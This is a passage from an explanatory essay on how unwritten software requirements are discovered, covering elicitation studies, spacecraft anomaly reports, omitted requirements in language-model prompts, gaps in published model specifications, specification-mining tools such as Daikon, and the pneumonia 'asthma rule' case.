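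Aranda and colleagues call an element visible if analysts identify it significantly more often than half the time. Among the recycling concepts and processes, 47% were visible, most analysts missed 44%, and the rest were too close to half to classify. For messaging, 23% were visible and most analysts missed 46%. Years of experience made no apparent difference. The visible elements clustered around something central, such as the battery or the machine that sorts it, and analysts tended to miss those further away. A second analyst may therefore add little, because two analysts who each find 40% of the elements cover 80% between them only if they find different ones.

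In the other two studies, analysts listened to a recording that mentioned every element, wrote a report, and then answered a questionnaire about the same material. For messaging, the reports contained 35% of the elements and the questionnaire answers contained 71%. For recycling, the figures were 56% and 67%. Only 24 people took part, and the questions may have helped them remember, but analysts seem to learn a good deal from listening that they never write down.

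Better questions seem to help more than experience does. Aranda and colleagues describe an experiment by Agarwal and Tanniru in which inexperienced interviewers with a structured set of questions outperformed experienced ones without it. In a 2006 systematic review, *Effectiveness of requirements elicitation techniques*, Alan Davis and colleagues concluded that interviews, preferably structured ones, were among the most effective techniques, and that analysts' experience did not appear to matter. They found that card sorting, ranking and thinking aloud tended to do worse, but warned that other researchers had not replicated most of the underlying studies.

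I would not read these experiments as showing that interviews find half of what people leave unsaid.

The people playing the client had a checklist and could answer any question, so none of the requirements in the experiments were tacit. A structured interview also needs someone to write the questions, and that person can only ask about what they already suspect matters.

### Watching people work

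An observer follows a worker through a day, notes where the work differs from the official description, and asks about each difference on the spot. The worker doesn't have to recall or summarise anything, because the reason for the difference is usually in front of them both.

Sporsem and colleagues did a field study at DNV, a company that certifies ships and was replacing the software its surveyors use for inspections. DNV's developers had already held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors, and they tested new features with the same group every two or three months. The researchers interviewed nine people, including developers and surveyors, and spent more than 80 hours accompanying seven surveyors.

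On board, they saw that surveyors had time to record faults only in short, unpredictable breaks, such as while the crew tested a tank for gas. Recording a fault in the application took many taps, so surveyors took photographs or made handwritten notes instead. In interviews, surveyors had described their work more simply and left such details out. DNV had added a chat function, hoping to capture how surveyors solved problems together, but surveyors discussed anything complicated by phone. An earlier checklist had marked newly added items in red, but a later system dropped the marking, so surveyors had to search through menus for the new items.

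The red marking is a clear example of an unwritten requirement, since the old checklist met it and the developers of its replacement didn't know it mattered. But surveyors could have told an interviewer about it, so it is weaker evidence for the value of observation than the short breaks. Sporsem and colleagues recommend observation more for understanding people's work than for collecting individual requirements. They don't say which of their findings DNV acted on, so it is unclear whether anyone adopted the requirements.

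### Scenarios and prototypes

A scenario is a short story about one person using the system. The analyst and stakeholders go through it step by step, asking what the person sees, what could go wrong and what should happen then. Suppose a tenant who writes little English reports a burst pipe at eleven on a Saturday night. Somebody may well ask what the message would look like, and then whether the model would understand that it is urgent. But this depends on the scenario's author having thought of such a tenant. There is little field evidence on how well scenarios work. Palomares and colleagues cite a series of American surveys in which the use of scenarios fell between 2003 and 2013 while the use of interviews rose, but these figures measure only popularity.

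Prototypes help because users who cannot specify a screen in advance can often judge one in front of them, which the software engineer Barry Boehm summed up as "I'll know it when I see it". The developer builds a rough version, gives someone a realistic task, watches for hesitation or objections, and asks about the reasons. People work out the requirement from the objection, and the developer changes the prototype.

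In one of the Swedish projects, the team was moving an existing system to a new platform and took requirements from the old system's code, because the new system had to do the same things. Yet the customer did not know exactly what to change until tests of the new system went wrong. Reading the code was a kind of inspection, but it did not reveal what the customer wanted before the tests did.

Prototypes have recently come to take much less work to build. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes an exam-grading system that Weber built with an AI coding assistant, without writing any code by hand. On the third day, a report for students attending grade-review meetings passed its tests but was still wrong. The acceptance criteria required a checkbox for each marking criterion, but students needed feedback they could read. Weber noticed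 this missing requirement when the report was in use and met it in two revisions, with each iteration taking minutes.

Weber was the developer, the user and the subject expert, so there was no one else to consult. Most projects will be slower. Still, Weber and colleagues conclude that specifying a tacit requirement in advance can now take more work than building something and reacting to it. A quick prototype is therefore a strong alternative to inspection wherever a user can see the fault. Inspection is more likely to help with faults like the repairs model's bias toward fluent writers, which would not show in a handful of rankings.

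A prototype can also give people new wants. *Dead Code Doesn't Talk* (2026) describes a university course in which 20 student teams met clients drawn from 18 researchers on campus. Several clients said a live game demonstration had led them to voice feature wishes they had not formed before. The demonstration seems to have created preferences at least as much as it uncovered them.

What people see affects what they ask for, too. Aranda and colleagues recount a study by Engelbrektsson, who ran four focus groups on the design of a new tram. Slides prompted more comments about the entrance and doors than a real tram did, possibly because some pictures drew attention to the steep steps.

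### What spacecraft anomalies revealed

The most detailed counts come from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs robotic space missions for NASA. Its engineers file an anomaly report whenever a system behaves in a way they didn't expect, even if the behavior later proves correct. In *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski studied 326 software reports from tests of the twin Mars Exploration Rovers and 189 reports of critical in-flight anomalies on seven other spacecraft. They independently classified every report by what had triggered the anomaly and what the engineers had fixed, then resolved their differences. Of these, 65 test reports and 25 in-flight reports involved what they call requirements discovery.

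| What the report revealed and how engineers responded | Testing (326 reports) | In flight (189 critical reports) |
|---|---|---|
| New requirement, changed the software | 35 | 11 |
| New requirement, changed a procedure | 3 | 7 |
| Misunderstood requirement, improved the documentation | 5 | 3 |
| Misunderstood requirement, changed nothing | 22 | 4 |

New requirements account for 38 of the test reports (12%) and 18 of the in-flight reports (10%). Lutz and Mikulski (2004) extended the test set to 463 reports in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*. They counted 46 new requirements that led to software changes and three that led to new procedures, together about 11% of the reports.

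In testing, new requirements mostly came from interactions between components. For example, one component had to wait for a motor to complete its first move, and the software had to re-enable a reset driver during a reboot. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski look more closely at the 11 in-flight cases that led to new software requirements. Seven involved rare events. In one, debris temporarily blinded a spacecraft, which then had difficulty determining its position, and engineers added software to help it handle similar events. In another, two redundant units both failed and a message queue overflowed. In the other four cases, the new requirements compensated for hardware problems, including a damaged solar panel that could not unfold as planned and sensors that picked up noise from a nearby antenna.

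Engineers handled seven more in-flight discoveries by changing operating procedures. For example, after two simultaneous data streams caused a problem, they introduced a procedure for sending one at a time. This avoids the risk of altering flight software, but operators must remember the rule. On a mission lasting many years, the people who know the reason for it may leave.

The 34 misunderstandings, in which the software behaved correctly but surprised people, are also useful. On one spacecraft, "deploy" meant closing an instrument's cover and "stow" meant opening it. In one test, commands sent to a switched-off unit ran when it restarted, as the specification required, although the tester had expected the unit to reject them. Lutz and Mikulski recommend treating such false alarms as warnings, because the same behavior may later surprise an operator. They note that in all four in-flight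 cases where engineers changed nothing, the reports included a warning that the same confusion could arise on other spacecraft.

These studies give clear answers to two of the three case questions. Unexpected behaviour came first, and engineers adopted the new requirements by changing software or procedures. It is less clear whether the requirements had been missing, because Lutz and Mikulski use "requirement" to mean a demand on the software. Everyone already wanted the spacecraft to keep track of its position. In Jackson's terms, the engineers had a false or incomplete account of the environment, E, and had to change the specification, S, to satisfy a requirement, R, that they already had. The damaged solar panel is a similar case. The table lists 56 new requirements, but probably far fewer of them were wants that nobody had stated.

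Lutz and Mikulski found it hard to see how earlier requirements work could have prevented the in-flight changes, although they thought that thorough analysis of hazards and possible failures would help. In their *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations*, only 36 of 199 critical anomalies (18%) occurred during phases such as launch, entry into orbit or landing, so concentrating on the obviously dangerous phases would not have been enough. Engineers also could not have learned from reading the code that debris would blind the spacecraft.

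Missing requirements also occur outside spacecraft projects. Lutz and Mikulski cite a study by Lauesen and Vinter of 200 defect reports from the first few months after a product's release. About half involved requirements, and the most common cause was a missing requirement.

### Omissions that nobody noticed

These field studies count only the omissions that somebody eventually noticed. The spacecraft engineers had a form for recording surprises and operators whose job was to watch for them. The housing association's tenants have neither, and a tenant who waits three days for a plumber cannot see that a neighbour waited three hours. A project may have few reported omissions because its requirements were good or because nobody was in a position to complain. For the same reason, field studies cannot measure what proportion of unwritten requirements interviews or prototypes find.

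Two independent searches can give a rough estimate of how many omissions remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds 20 omissions, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the omissions on the first team's list. If it also found half of all the omissions, there are about 30 in total. The teams found 25 between them, so about five remain.

The calculation assumes that a team is no more likely to find an omission if the other team found it. Aranda and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, since their analysts tended to notice the same central elements and miss the same distant ones. Two teams of interviewers would then find more of the same omissions than the calculation assumes, and the estimate would be too low. Pairing interviews with a different kind of search, such as model inspection, might reduce this error, but both would still miss a requirement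 that nobody involved cared about.

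## Measurements of unwritten requirements in language-model prompts

Researchers can measure omissions in a more controlled way with language models than in field studies. They can list requirements, leave some out of the prompt (the model's written instructions) and count how often the answers still satisfy the omitted ones. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Prompts Don't Say* for three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code.

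### Leaving requirements out on purpose

Yang and colleagues drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks. Of the 60, 21 came from prompts that developers had published, and 14 came from asking GPT-4o to brainstorm ways the system might fail. The other 25 came from error analysis, in which GPT-4o read three smaller models' answers to sample questions and suggested what was missing. The researchers removed near-duplicates and very specific items, then kept GPT-4o's suggestions only if at least one of three human annotators picked them as important. Of the final requirements, 24 are conditional, meaning that they apply only to some inputs, and three of those came from developers' prompts. For instance, a travel adviser should mention visas only when the trip crosses a border.

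Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements. The team shuffled the requirements, then used numbers 1 to 10 for the first prompt, 2 to 11 for the second, and so on, wrapping around at the end of the list. Each requirement therefore appeared in ten of the 20 prompts. A short program or a language model checked every answer against all 20 requirements. A human annotator reviewed 1,095 of these verdicts and agreed with about 96%.

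Leaving a requirement out of the prompt reduced how often models satisfied it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 93.1 points in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases, a model satisfied an unstated requirement in at least 98% of its answers to a given prompt.

| Type of unstated requirement | Cases in which the model met it reliably |
|---|---|
| Applies to every input | 53.2% |
| Conditional | 22.9% |
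| Format | 70.7% |
| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| From developers' prompts | 65.2% |
| From brainstorming | 40.0% |
| From error analysis | 21.5% |
| All | 41.1% |

The figure for error analysis is low partly because those requirements came from other models' mistakes. The figure for conditional requirements is, if anything, too high, because the checker counted a requirement as satisfied whenever it didn't apply. A travel adviser that never mentioned visas, for example, still passed on every domestic trip. The overall figure of 41.1% also depends on which requirements were on the list. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with health advice and lesson planning, it was 25.1%.

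Models satisfy requirements less reliably when a prompt states many of them. The models satisfied a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, GPT-4o satisfied them 85.0% of the time and Llama 3.3, a smaller model, 79.7%. Some requirements conflict, such as making an explanation accessible to beginners and describing every library the code uses. Others were satisfied less often without any obvious conflict. Software that searched for the best subset to state raised Llama's average score by 3.8 points while cutting the prompts' length by more than 40%, mostly because many requirements didn't need stating. This was possible only because the researchers already had a test for every requirement.

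That is also the main limit of the experiment, because a requirement with a test is part of the specification even if the prompt omits it. Yang and colleagues measured the harm from leaving a requirement out of a prompt, not how often developers discover what they have left out.

The models are dated too. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 appeared in 2024 and o3-mini, the third model, in early 2025. Stronger models will probably meet more unstated requirements, as o3-mini did (44.7% of cases). The pattern held for the somewhat newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, and later studies of other tasks suggest that the problem persists. In *τ-Rec-Books* (2026), which included GPT-6.1 Sol, agents recommended books to simulated users. When users volunteered their requirements, agents succeeded in all four attempts at a task 95.5% of the time. This fell to 9.9% when agents had to infer the requirements from which books a user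 rejected. Most failures came from recommending a book without first checking the user's reaction to it. A simple program that worked through a list of possible hidden requirements solved 43 of the 45 solvable tasks in which requirements were hidden, but developers don't have such a list.

*When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) analyses 47 programming problems on which removing a detail from the prompt consistently improved the models' code. In some of them, a stated limit on input size had led the model to use a faster but buggy method.

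### Why a requirement that the model meets stays hidden

Developers usually write a prompt, read some outputs and add an instruction when something looks wrong. Suppose the housing association uses a language model to draft replies to tenants, and the model always includes the emergency phone number when someone reports a gas leak. Nothing looks wrong, so nobody writes the requirement down or tests for it. The prompt seems complete, but the number appears only because of how the supplier trained that version of the model. If the next version omits the number, the association has no instruction to prevent this and no test to detect it.

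Yang and colleagues measured the effect across three versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Satisfaction of unstated requirements fell by more than 20 points in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Even the minor update from the May to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o made product descriptions 48% less likely to be easy to skim.

They also give a formula for how many outputs a developer must read to have probability p of discovering an unstated requirement:

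N = log(1 − p) / log(1 − r × v × n)

Here r is the share of inputs to which the requirement applies, v is how often the model violates it when it applies, and n is the chance that the reader notices a violation. The formula assumes that outputs are independent. If a requirement applies to 20% of inputs, the model violates it half the time and the reader notices every violation, the reader needs to read 29 outputs to have a 95% chance of discovering the requirement.

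As long as the model always includes the phone number, v is zero and reading its replies will not reveal the requirement. Suppose the new version omits the number from half of its replies about emergencies, and emergencies make up 5% of messages. Staff who notice every omission must read 119 replies for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they notice only one omission in five, they must read 598 for the same chance.

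Yang and colleagues recommend testing all known requirements after each update, including those missing from the prompt. This doesn't help with requirements that nobody has listed. An easy alternative is to run the old and new versions on the same messages and compare the replies, since a missing phone number is much easier to notice next to a reply that includes one. Inspecting the old model might also reveal the habit before it disappeared, but someone would still have to recognise that it was worth keeping.

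### Graders who change their criteria

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that a requirement often changes while the developer reads, whereas the formula treats it as fixed. They recruited nine people through Twitter, all with experience of building products on language models, and asked them to write automatic checks for a system that picked out well-known people and organisations in 100 tweets. The participants thought aloud while using a tool called EvalGen for up to 40 minutes. It suggested criteria, collected their good or bad marks on outputs, and chose the checks that best matched those marks.

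Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept answers in which most of the items were proper nouns. Another participant reconsidered a rule against hashtags after seeing that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Two people graded outputs before choosing any criteria, and one of them found rules that the prompt didn't contain.

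The criteria that participants added on the spot are good evidence that reading outputs can bring out unwritten requirements. The loosened criteria are harder to judge. The proper-noun rule may have been too strict from the start, or the participants may have lowered their standards to suit what the model could do. Forty minutes is too short to settle whether they were discovering requirements or creating them. Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria would keep changing with more time, because they depend on the outputs people see.

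Nine volunteers and one task are a small basis for a general claim. The model, GPT-3.5, is obsolete, but that matters less because the finding is about people. Two later papers report similar findings. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study, experts made their criteria for a chatbot more descriptive as they reviewed them, and found disagreements with the automatic grader when they compared its scores with the outputs. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) reports that people's standards for rating research ideas changed between two rounds, so a system tuned to the first round no longer matched their standards by the second.

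### Finding gaps in published model specifications

Some AI companies publish long documents, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec*, about how their models should behave. OpenAI's tests mostly measure whether models comply with the spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 prompts to test 225 clauses and found compliance ranging from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Because each prompt starts from an existing clause, these tests are not designed to find missing clauses.

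Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for gaps by comparing models. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, picked pairs at random, and had language models write requests that set the two values against each other. In one request, a user about to address a board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve models answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured each value. The researchers measured disagreement on a request as the standard deviation of the twelve scores for whichever value divided the models more. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of about 300,000 requests.

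Zhang and colleagues tested whether disagreement between models points to faults in the *Model Spec*. They had three models judge five OpenAI models' answers against it. The judges faulted all five answers on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, but on 5.1% of requests where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. If answers vary widely and none is acceptable, the document's requirements may be impossible to meet, or all five models may simply have behaved badly. The judges agreed with one another only moderately, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mostly to ambiguous wording.

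Many of the problems they describe are conflicts between written principles, such as assuming that users mean well and avoiding harm, with no rule about which takes priority. One example comes closer to an unwritten requirement. A user in danger asked how to build weapons for self-defence, and all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some suggested safer ways to stay protected, while others offered no alternatives. The judges rated all the answers compliant because the document didn't clearly favour the more helpful ones.

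Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, argue that disagreement between models is an unreliable sign of a gap in a document. Models can differ because of their training even when the document is clear, and they can all resolve a real gap in the same way. The second problem is common in programming. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports that, on 50% to 73% of the underspecified tasks in one benchmark, depending on the model, ten attempts produced programs that behaved indistinguishably. Comparing those programs would not have shown a developer that the description was incomplete. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) recommends using models from different vendors, which should help because models from one family tend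 to share biases.

Xie and colleagues split the August 2026 version of the *Model Spec* into 405 rules and asked Claude Opus 5 to find pairs that no answer could satisfy together, with a concrete situation as proof of each. It reported 13 pairs, and two human reviewers confirmed five of them. One conflict arises when a user asks the model to add comments to broken code and return only the code. The model should leave alone whatever the user didn't ask it to change, but it should also return code that runs. OpenAI's staff responded positively and began internal discussions, but they have not yet changed the document. This method works on current documents and the whole search cost only about $56, but it looks for clashes between written rules, not for subjects the document never mentions.

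### Where reading outputs falls short

All four groups (Yang, Shankar, Zhang, Xie and their colleagues) worked from outputs or documents and did not look inside a model, so their results cannot show whether inspection would have found more. The results do show that reading outputs is a serious alternative to inspection, since it supplied 25 of Yang and colleagues' 60 requirements, more than either of the other sources.

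A study of newer models also suggests that people or software reading a specification need to see concrete outputs as well. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 4,487 programs that had passed their benchmarks' tests, written by models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, and found that 34.4% violated the task's requirements. The task stated or implied most of these requirements but the tests failed to check them, so the figure mainly measures unmet requirements rather than unwritten ones. On three of the five benchmarks, the researchers also tried a less intensive search. By comparing each task with its tests and a reference solution, before seeing any of the models' programs, they caught 13.4% of the violations that the full audit had found. When they also audited a few of the programs and reused the resulting tests on the rest, they caught 72.4%.

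Yang and colleagues' formula helps identify which requirements a reader of outputs is likely to miss. If a requirement is rarely relevant, r is small and the reader needs many more outputs. That alone is a fairly weak argument for inspection, since language models can now read thousands of outputs cheaply. Inspection has a clearer advantage when the test data contains no relevant input, because a rule inside the model may be readable before any input triggers it.

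Models meet so few conditional requirements unprompted that finding these requirements by inspection would be useful, but inspection may miss many of those on Yang and colleagues' list. Many call for additional content, such as a warning about the weather or a note on visas. A model that never gives the warning may contain no feature that corresponds to it, and a missing feature is easy to overlook.

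Inspection is most promising where n is close to zero because no single output looks wrong, as with the repairs model's preference for fluent writers. Output statistics could also reveal that preference, but only if somebody thought to measure message length.

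## Recovering unstated rules from ordinary programs

Programmers often inherit code that depends on rules nobody wrote down, so they can change the code and break a rule they didn't know existed. In the early 2000s, three research groups published tools for recovering such rules from the finished program. This kind of work, often called specification mining, is the closest precedent for inspecting a trained model, and its results are easier to check because people can read the program.

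### Invariants from program runs

An invariant is a condition that holds every time a program reaches a certain point, such as a list being sorted whenever a search of it begins. *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) describes Daikon, a tool that infers likely invariants from a program's runs. Daikon adds code that records the values of variables whenever the program enters or leaves a procedure. It then checks the recorded values against a fixed list of simple patterns, such as "x is constant", "x < y" and "y = ax + b", and drops a pattern at the first counterexample. It also tries the patterns on quantities that the program may never compute, such as the length or sum of an array (a numbered list of values).

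Some patterns survive by luck, so Daikon estimates how likely that is. If the values of x spread evenly over r whole numbers that include zero, the probability that s samples all miss zero is

(1 − 1/r)ˢ

Daikon reports a pattern only if the probability of seeing it by chance is below a limit, which Ernst and colleagues set at 1%. If x could take 100 possible values, including zero, Daikon would need 459 samples without a zero before it reported that x is never zero. Ernst and colleagues recommend a much stricter limit in practice, because the tool may test millions of patterns.

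Ernst and colleagues took their first example from a textbook by David Gries, who gives each program a formal specification. A short program adds up N elements of an array B and puts the total in S. They ran it on 100 random arrays of 7 to 13 numbers. Daikon reported the result that Gries had specified, S = sum(B). It also reported that N equals the length of B, a condition that Gries had left out but that is essential for S to be the sum of the whole array. But it also reported that N lies between 7 and 13, which was true only of the test arrays.

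The missing condition came from the tests, which the researchers had written with Gries's purpose in mind, so finding it is a less clear success for inspection than it looks. It didn't come from the code, since the same code could add up just the first part of a longer array.

In a more realistic trial, two programmers used Daikon's output while adding a feature to a 563-line text-replacement program that had no comments or other documentation. They expected one variable to be smaller than another whenever a certain procedure began, but Daikon reported only that it was never larger. The programmers looked up the runs in which the two were equal and found that the program sometimes wrote past the end of a 100-element array. Apparently nobody had noticed this error, although the program came with 5,542 test cases.

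Ernst and colleagues accept that careful reading and ordinary debugging could have revealed everything the programmers learned, but think the programmers would almost certainly not have thought to check. The programmers' expectation also mattered, because "never larger" looks harmless to anyone who wasn't expecting "smaller". This was debugging by the first of the three case questions, since nobody needs to be asked whether a program should stay within its arrays.

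### Telling true invariants from false ones

The tests heavily affect how many of Daikon's invariants are true. In *Invariant Inference for Static Checking*, Nimmer and Ernst (2002) measured this on three small textbook programs, counting an invariant as correct if it could be part of a set that an automatic checker verified.

| Program | A few example calls | Tests written in 3 to 5 minutes | Tests written in about half an hour |
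|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint sets | 65% | 71% | 94% |
| Stack | 54% | 83% | 100% |
| Queue | 37% | 47% | 74% |

They also asked 41 experienced programmers to write enough invariants for the checker to confirm that a program would never stop with a runtime error. Each programmer worked on two of three programs, for up to an hour apiece. Nobody succeeded on one of the programs, a queue. On the other two, 36% of attempts succeeded without a tool, compared with 71% with the output of either Daikon or a rival tool called Houdini. Even Daikon's output from only a few example calls did no measurable harm, probably because the checker reported which invariants it could not verify.

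People do much worse without a checker. Staats, Hong and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding User Understanding*, gave 30 students at two Korean universities printed Java code with Daikon's invariants and asked them to mark each invariant correct or incorrect. On average, the students misclassified 9.1% to 31.7% of the correct invariants and 26.1% to 58.6% of the incorrect ones, depending on the program and the university. At one university, the average student accepted 41 of the stack program's 55 correct invariants but rejected only about 12 of its 30 incorrect ones. Professional experience, education and grades did not predict who did well.

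The students had the easier half of the problem, because Staats and colleagues told them to assume that the program was right. They only had to judge whether an invariant described what the code did. The researchers even removed the invariants about what a procedure should receive as input, because those depend on intentions that a tester cannot know. Programmers who knew the code would probably have made fewer mistakes than students who were new to it. But a housing manager reading a description of a model is in much the same position as the students, and must also decide whether the behaviour is acceptable.

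### Contradictions in the code

Daikon needs tests that exercise the program. In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, Engler, Chen and colleagues (2001) instead analysed the source code of Linux and OpenBSD without running it. They treated each line as evidence of what its programmer believed and looked for conflicting beliefs.

One Linux driver checked whether a pointer called "card" was null. A pointer holds a memory address, and a null pointer doesn't hold a valid one, so following it can crash the system. If "card" was null, the driver printed an error message, but it followed "card" to do so. The code that prints the message therefore assumes that "card" isn't null, even though it runs only when "card" is null. A reader can tell from this contradiction that the code is wrong, without consulting a specification.

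Other beliefs are only probable. Code that takes a lock, which stops other code from changing the same data, should normally release it later. If 999 of 1,000 paths through the code that call one function go on to call another, the programmers probably meant the two as a pair, and the exception is probably a bug. Engler and colleagues rank such exceptions by

z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is how often the supposed rule applied, e is how often the code followed it, and p₀ is the rate they expect, usually 0.9. A rule that holds 999 times in 1,000 gets a z of 10.4, while one that holds 9 times in 10 gets zero. The researchers started reading at the top of the list and stopped when too many reports were false.

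| What the tool looked for | Bugs | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting or redundant beliefs about null pointers | 205 | 40 |
| Unsafe use of addresses supplied by users | 35 | 19 (no count for one Linux version) |
| Results used without a check for failure | 195 | 37 |
| The wrong kind of check for failure | 5 | 6 |
| Use of memory after the program had released it | 23 | 11 |
| A missing second step, such as releasing a lock | 23 | 11 |

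The share of false reports ranges from about 16% to 55%, and reading further down the ranked lists would have raised it. The systems' developers received reports of almost all the bugs and fixed many of them immediately.

One of these bugs led the researchers to a rule they hadn't known about. Some Linux functions signal failure by returning an error code encoded as a memory address, and callers must use a special routine to detect it. The tool wrongly flagged a caller that did this correctly. While working out why, the researchers found another caller that checked for null instead, and so would have written to an invalid address after a failure. They then wrote a new check for the 78 functions that follow this convention, which found the five bugs in the fourth row of the table.

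This comes close to passing all three case questions. Reading code revealed the problem first, and the developers fixed the five bugs. The convention may well have been undocumented, like most rules in Linux, but it served to keep the system from corrupting its own memory, which everyone already wanted.

The ranking relies on most of the code being right. Engler and colleagues write that "programmers are usually right", which seems fair for locks in Linux. The ranking would fail on the housing association's records, where the common pattern is the fault. A tool looking for deviations there might infer the rule that fluent messages about leaks are urgent and short ones are not, then flag the one officer who sent a plumber straight to a tenant with a misspelt message.

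### Usage rules from traces

A third method recovers rules about the order in which programs should call a shared library's functions. *Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) illustrates it with a program that accepts network connections. The program should create a socket (an endpoint for communication), prepare it, accept connections, read and write data, and close everything at the end. The example has a bug that, under a rare condition, makes it stop without closing the socket.

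The method first records the program's calls in a trace. It links calls that use the same object, such as one socket, and cuts the trace into short sequences of linked calls. It replaces the socket numbers with standard names so that similar sequences look alike. A learning algorithm then builds a diagram of which call may follow which, with a weight on each step, and a final stage removes the rare steps. Since most runs close the socket, closing it becomes part of the rule, and a checking tool can use the rule to find paths that don't close it. The project's web page, *Specification Mining*, calls this taking a "vote" on what programs commonly do.

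Ammons and colleagues tried the method on a rule for copying and pasting in X11, a windowing system. X11's manual requires a program claiming ownership of the selected text to pass on the time of the event that prompted the claim. When they trained the tool on all their programs together, the tool failed to learn the rule because several programs broke it.

They therefore mined a rule from one program and checked 15 others against it one at a time. Eleven failed, and an expert examined each failure. Two programs had real bugs and three broke the rule harmlessly. In the other six cases, the rule was too narrow, so they widened it. The final rule closely matched the manual.

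The three harmless violations are more relevant to elicitation than the bugs. Those programs used the selection mechanism for private communication rather than for copying and pasting, so the rule did not suit them. The manual didn't mention this exception, and Ammons and colleagues concluded that it needed clarifying, but they don't report that anyone changed it. An expert working with the researchers made the judgements, and there was no user study.

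Yang, Evans and colleagues write in *Perracotta*, a later attempt to mine rules from imperfect traces, that inferring rules from program runs had so far worked well only on small programs under controlled conditions.

### Mining rules with language models

Language models can now propose rules without a fixed list of patterns. *Path2Spec* (2026) uses them to generate specifications for programs, and *SpecProbe* (2025) uses generated conditions on a program's results to look for mismatches between what the programmers intended and what the program does. The intention has to come from outside the code, because a condition that only described the code's behaviour would always hold.

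*SGCR* (2025), a code review system, includes a module for "implicit specification discovery." One language model reviews the code without seeing the project's written rules, so that the rules don't narrow its search. The system then retrieves the written rules that seem relevant to each suspected problem, has a group of other models check the problem against them, and combines their verdicts.

The second step should remove many imaginary problems, but it may also remove real ones that no written rule covers. SGCR's designers wanted to catch cases where a reviewer misses a violation of the project's rules. Despite its name, the module therefore seems better suited to finding unmet written requirements than unwritten ones.

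### Intended, accidental or wrong

Any rule a tool finds describes what a program does or what programs usually do, so someone still has to decide whether that behavior is intended. In Gries's program, the condition on the array's length was intended, but the range from 7 to 13 was an accident of the tests. In the text-replacement program, Daikon reported "never larger" instead of "smaller" only because the program had a bug. Daikon's output did not distinguish between these three kinds of rule.

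The people who made these decisions had advantages that someone inspecting a trained model may lack. One is that the parts of a program have names. Even the undocumented text-replacement program had a procedure called "makepat", and the programmers could guess that it made patterns. Engler and colleagues used names more systematically, calling them "latent specifications". To look for misuse of released memory, they considered only functions whose names contained words such as "free" or "dealloc", because testing every function would have taken too long. An additive model at least keeps the names of its inputs, but the internal units of a neural network have only the names that people guess for them afterwards.

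The other advantage is that most lines of code reflect a programmer's belief. A contradiction in a driver indicates a mistake because a person wrote both lines for a purpose, and the researchers could send the bug to a developer who knew what the code was for. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, so individual weights don't reflect a programmer's beliefs. If a network treats two similar leaks differently, this could be a fault, a sensible response to some detail, or a side effect of something else it learned, and no developer wrote the behavior and could explain which it is.

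The staff who labelled the housing association's records did have reasons for their choices, however, so Engler and colleagues' search for contradictions might work better on the labels than on the model. If two officers gave nearly identical leaks different priorities, a manager could ask them why.

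## Case reports from medical and image models

No programmer can explain the rules inside a trained model, but somebody may know how the training data came about and recognise what the model learned from it. Doctors did this in the best-known case of model inspection.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

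Another method produced readable if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, and one of its rules was surprising:

HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x)

According to this rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than others. Rich Caruana, who worked on the neural networks, recounts in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that the team showed the rule to the project's doctors, who regarded asthma as a serious risk factor. The doctors said the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals tended to admit them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care. This prompt care lowered their risk of dying below that of other patients. A hospital that relied on the rule might send asthmatics home without the care that had kept them alive.

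The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, that asthma lowers risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the team could have fixed this, for instance by retraining the networks without asthmatics. The team withheld the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. If pregnant women also received especially good care, a network might have recommended sending them home too. The team used logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could correct that by changing one weight.

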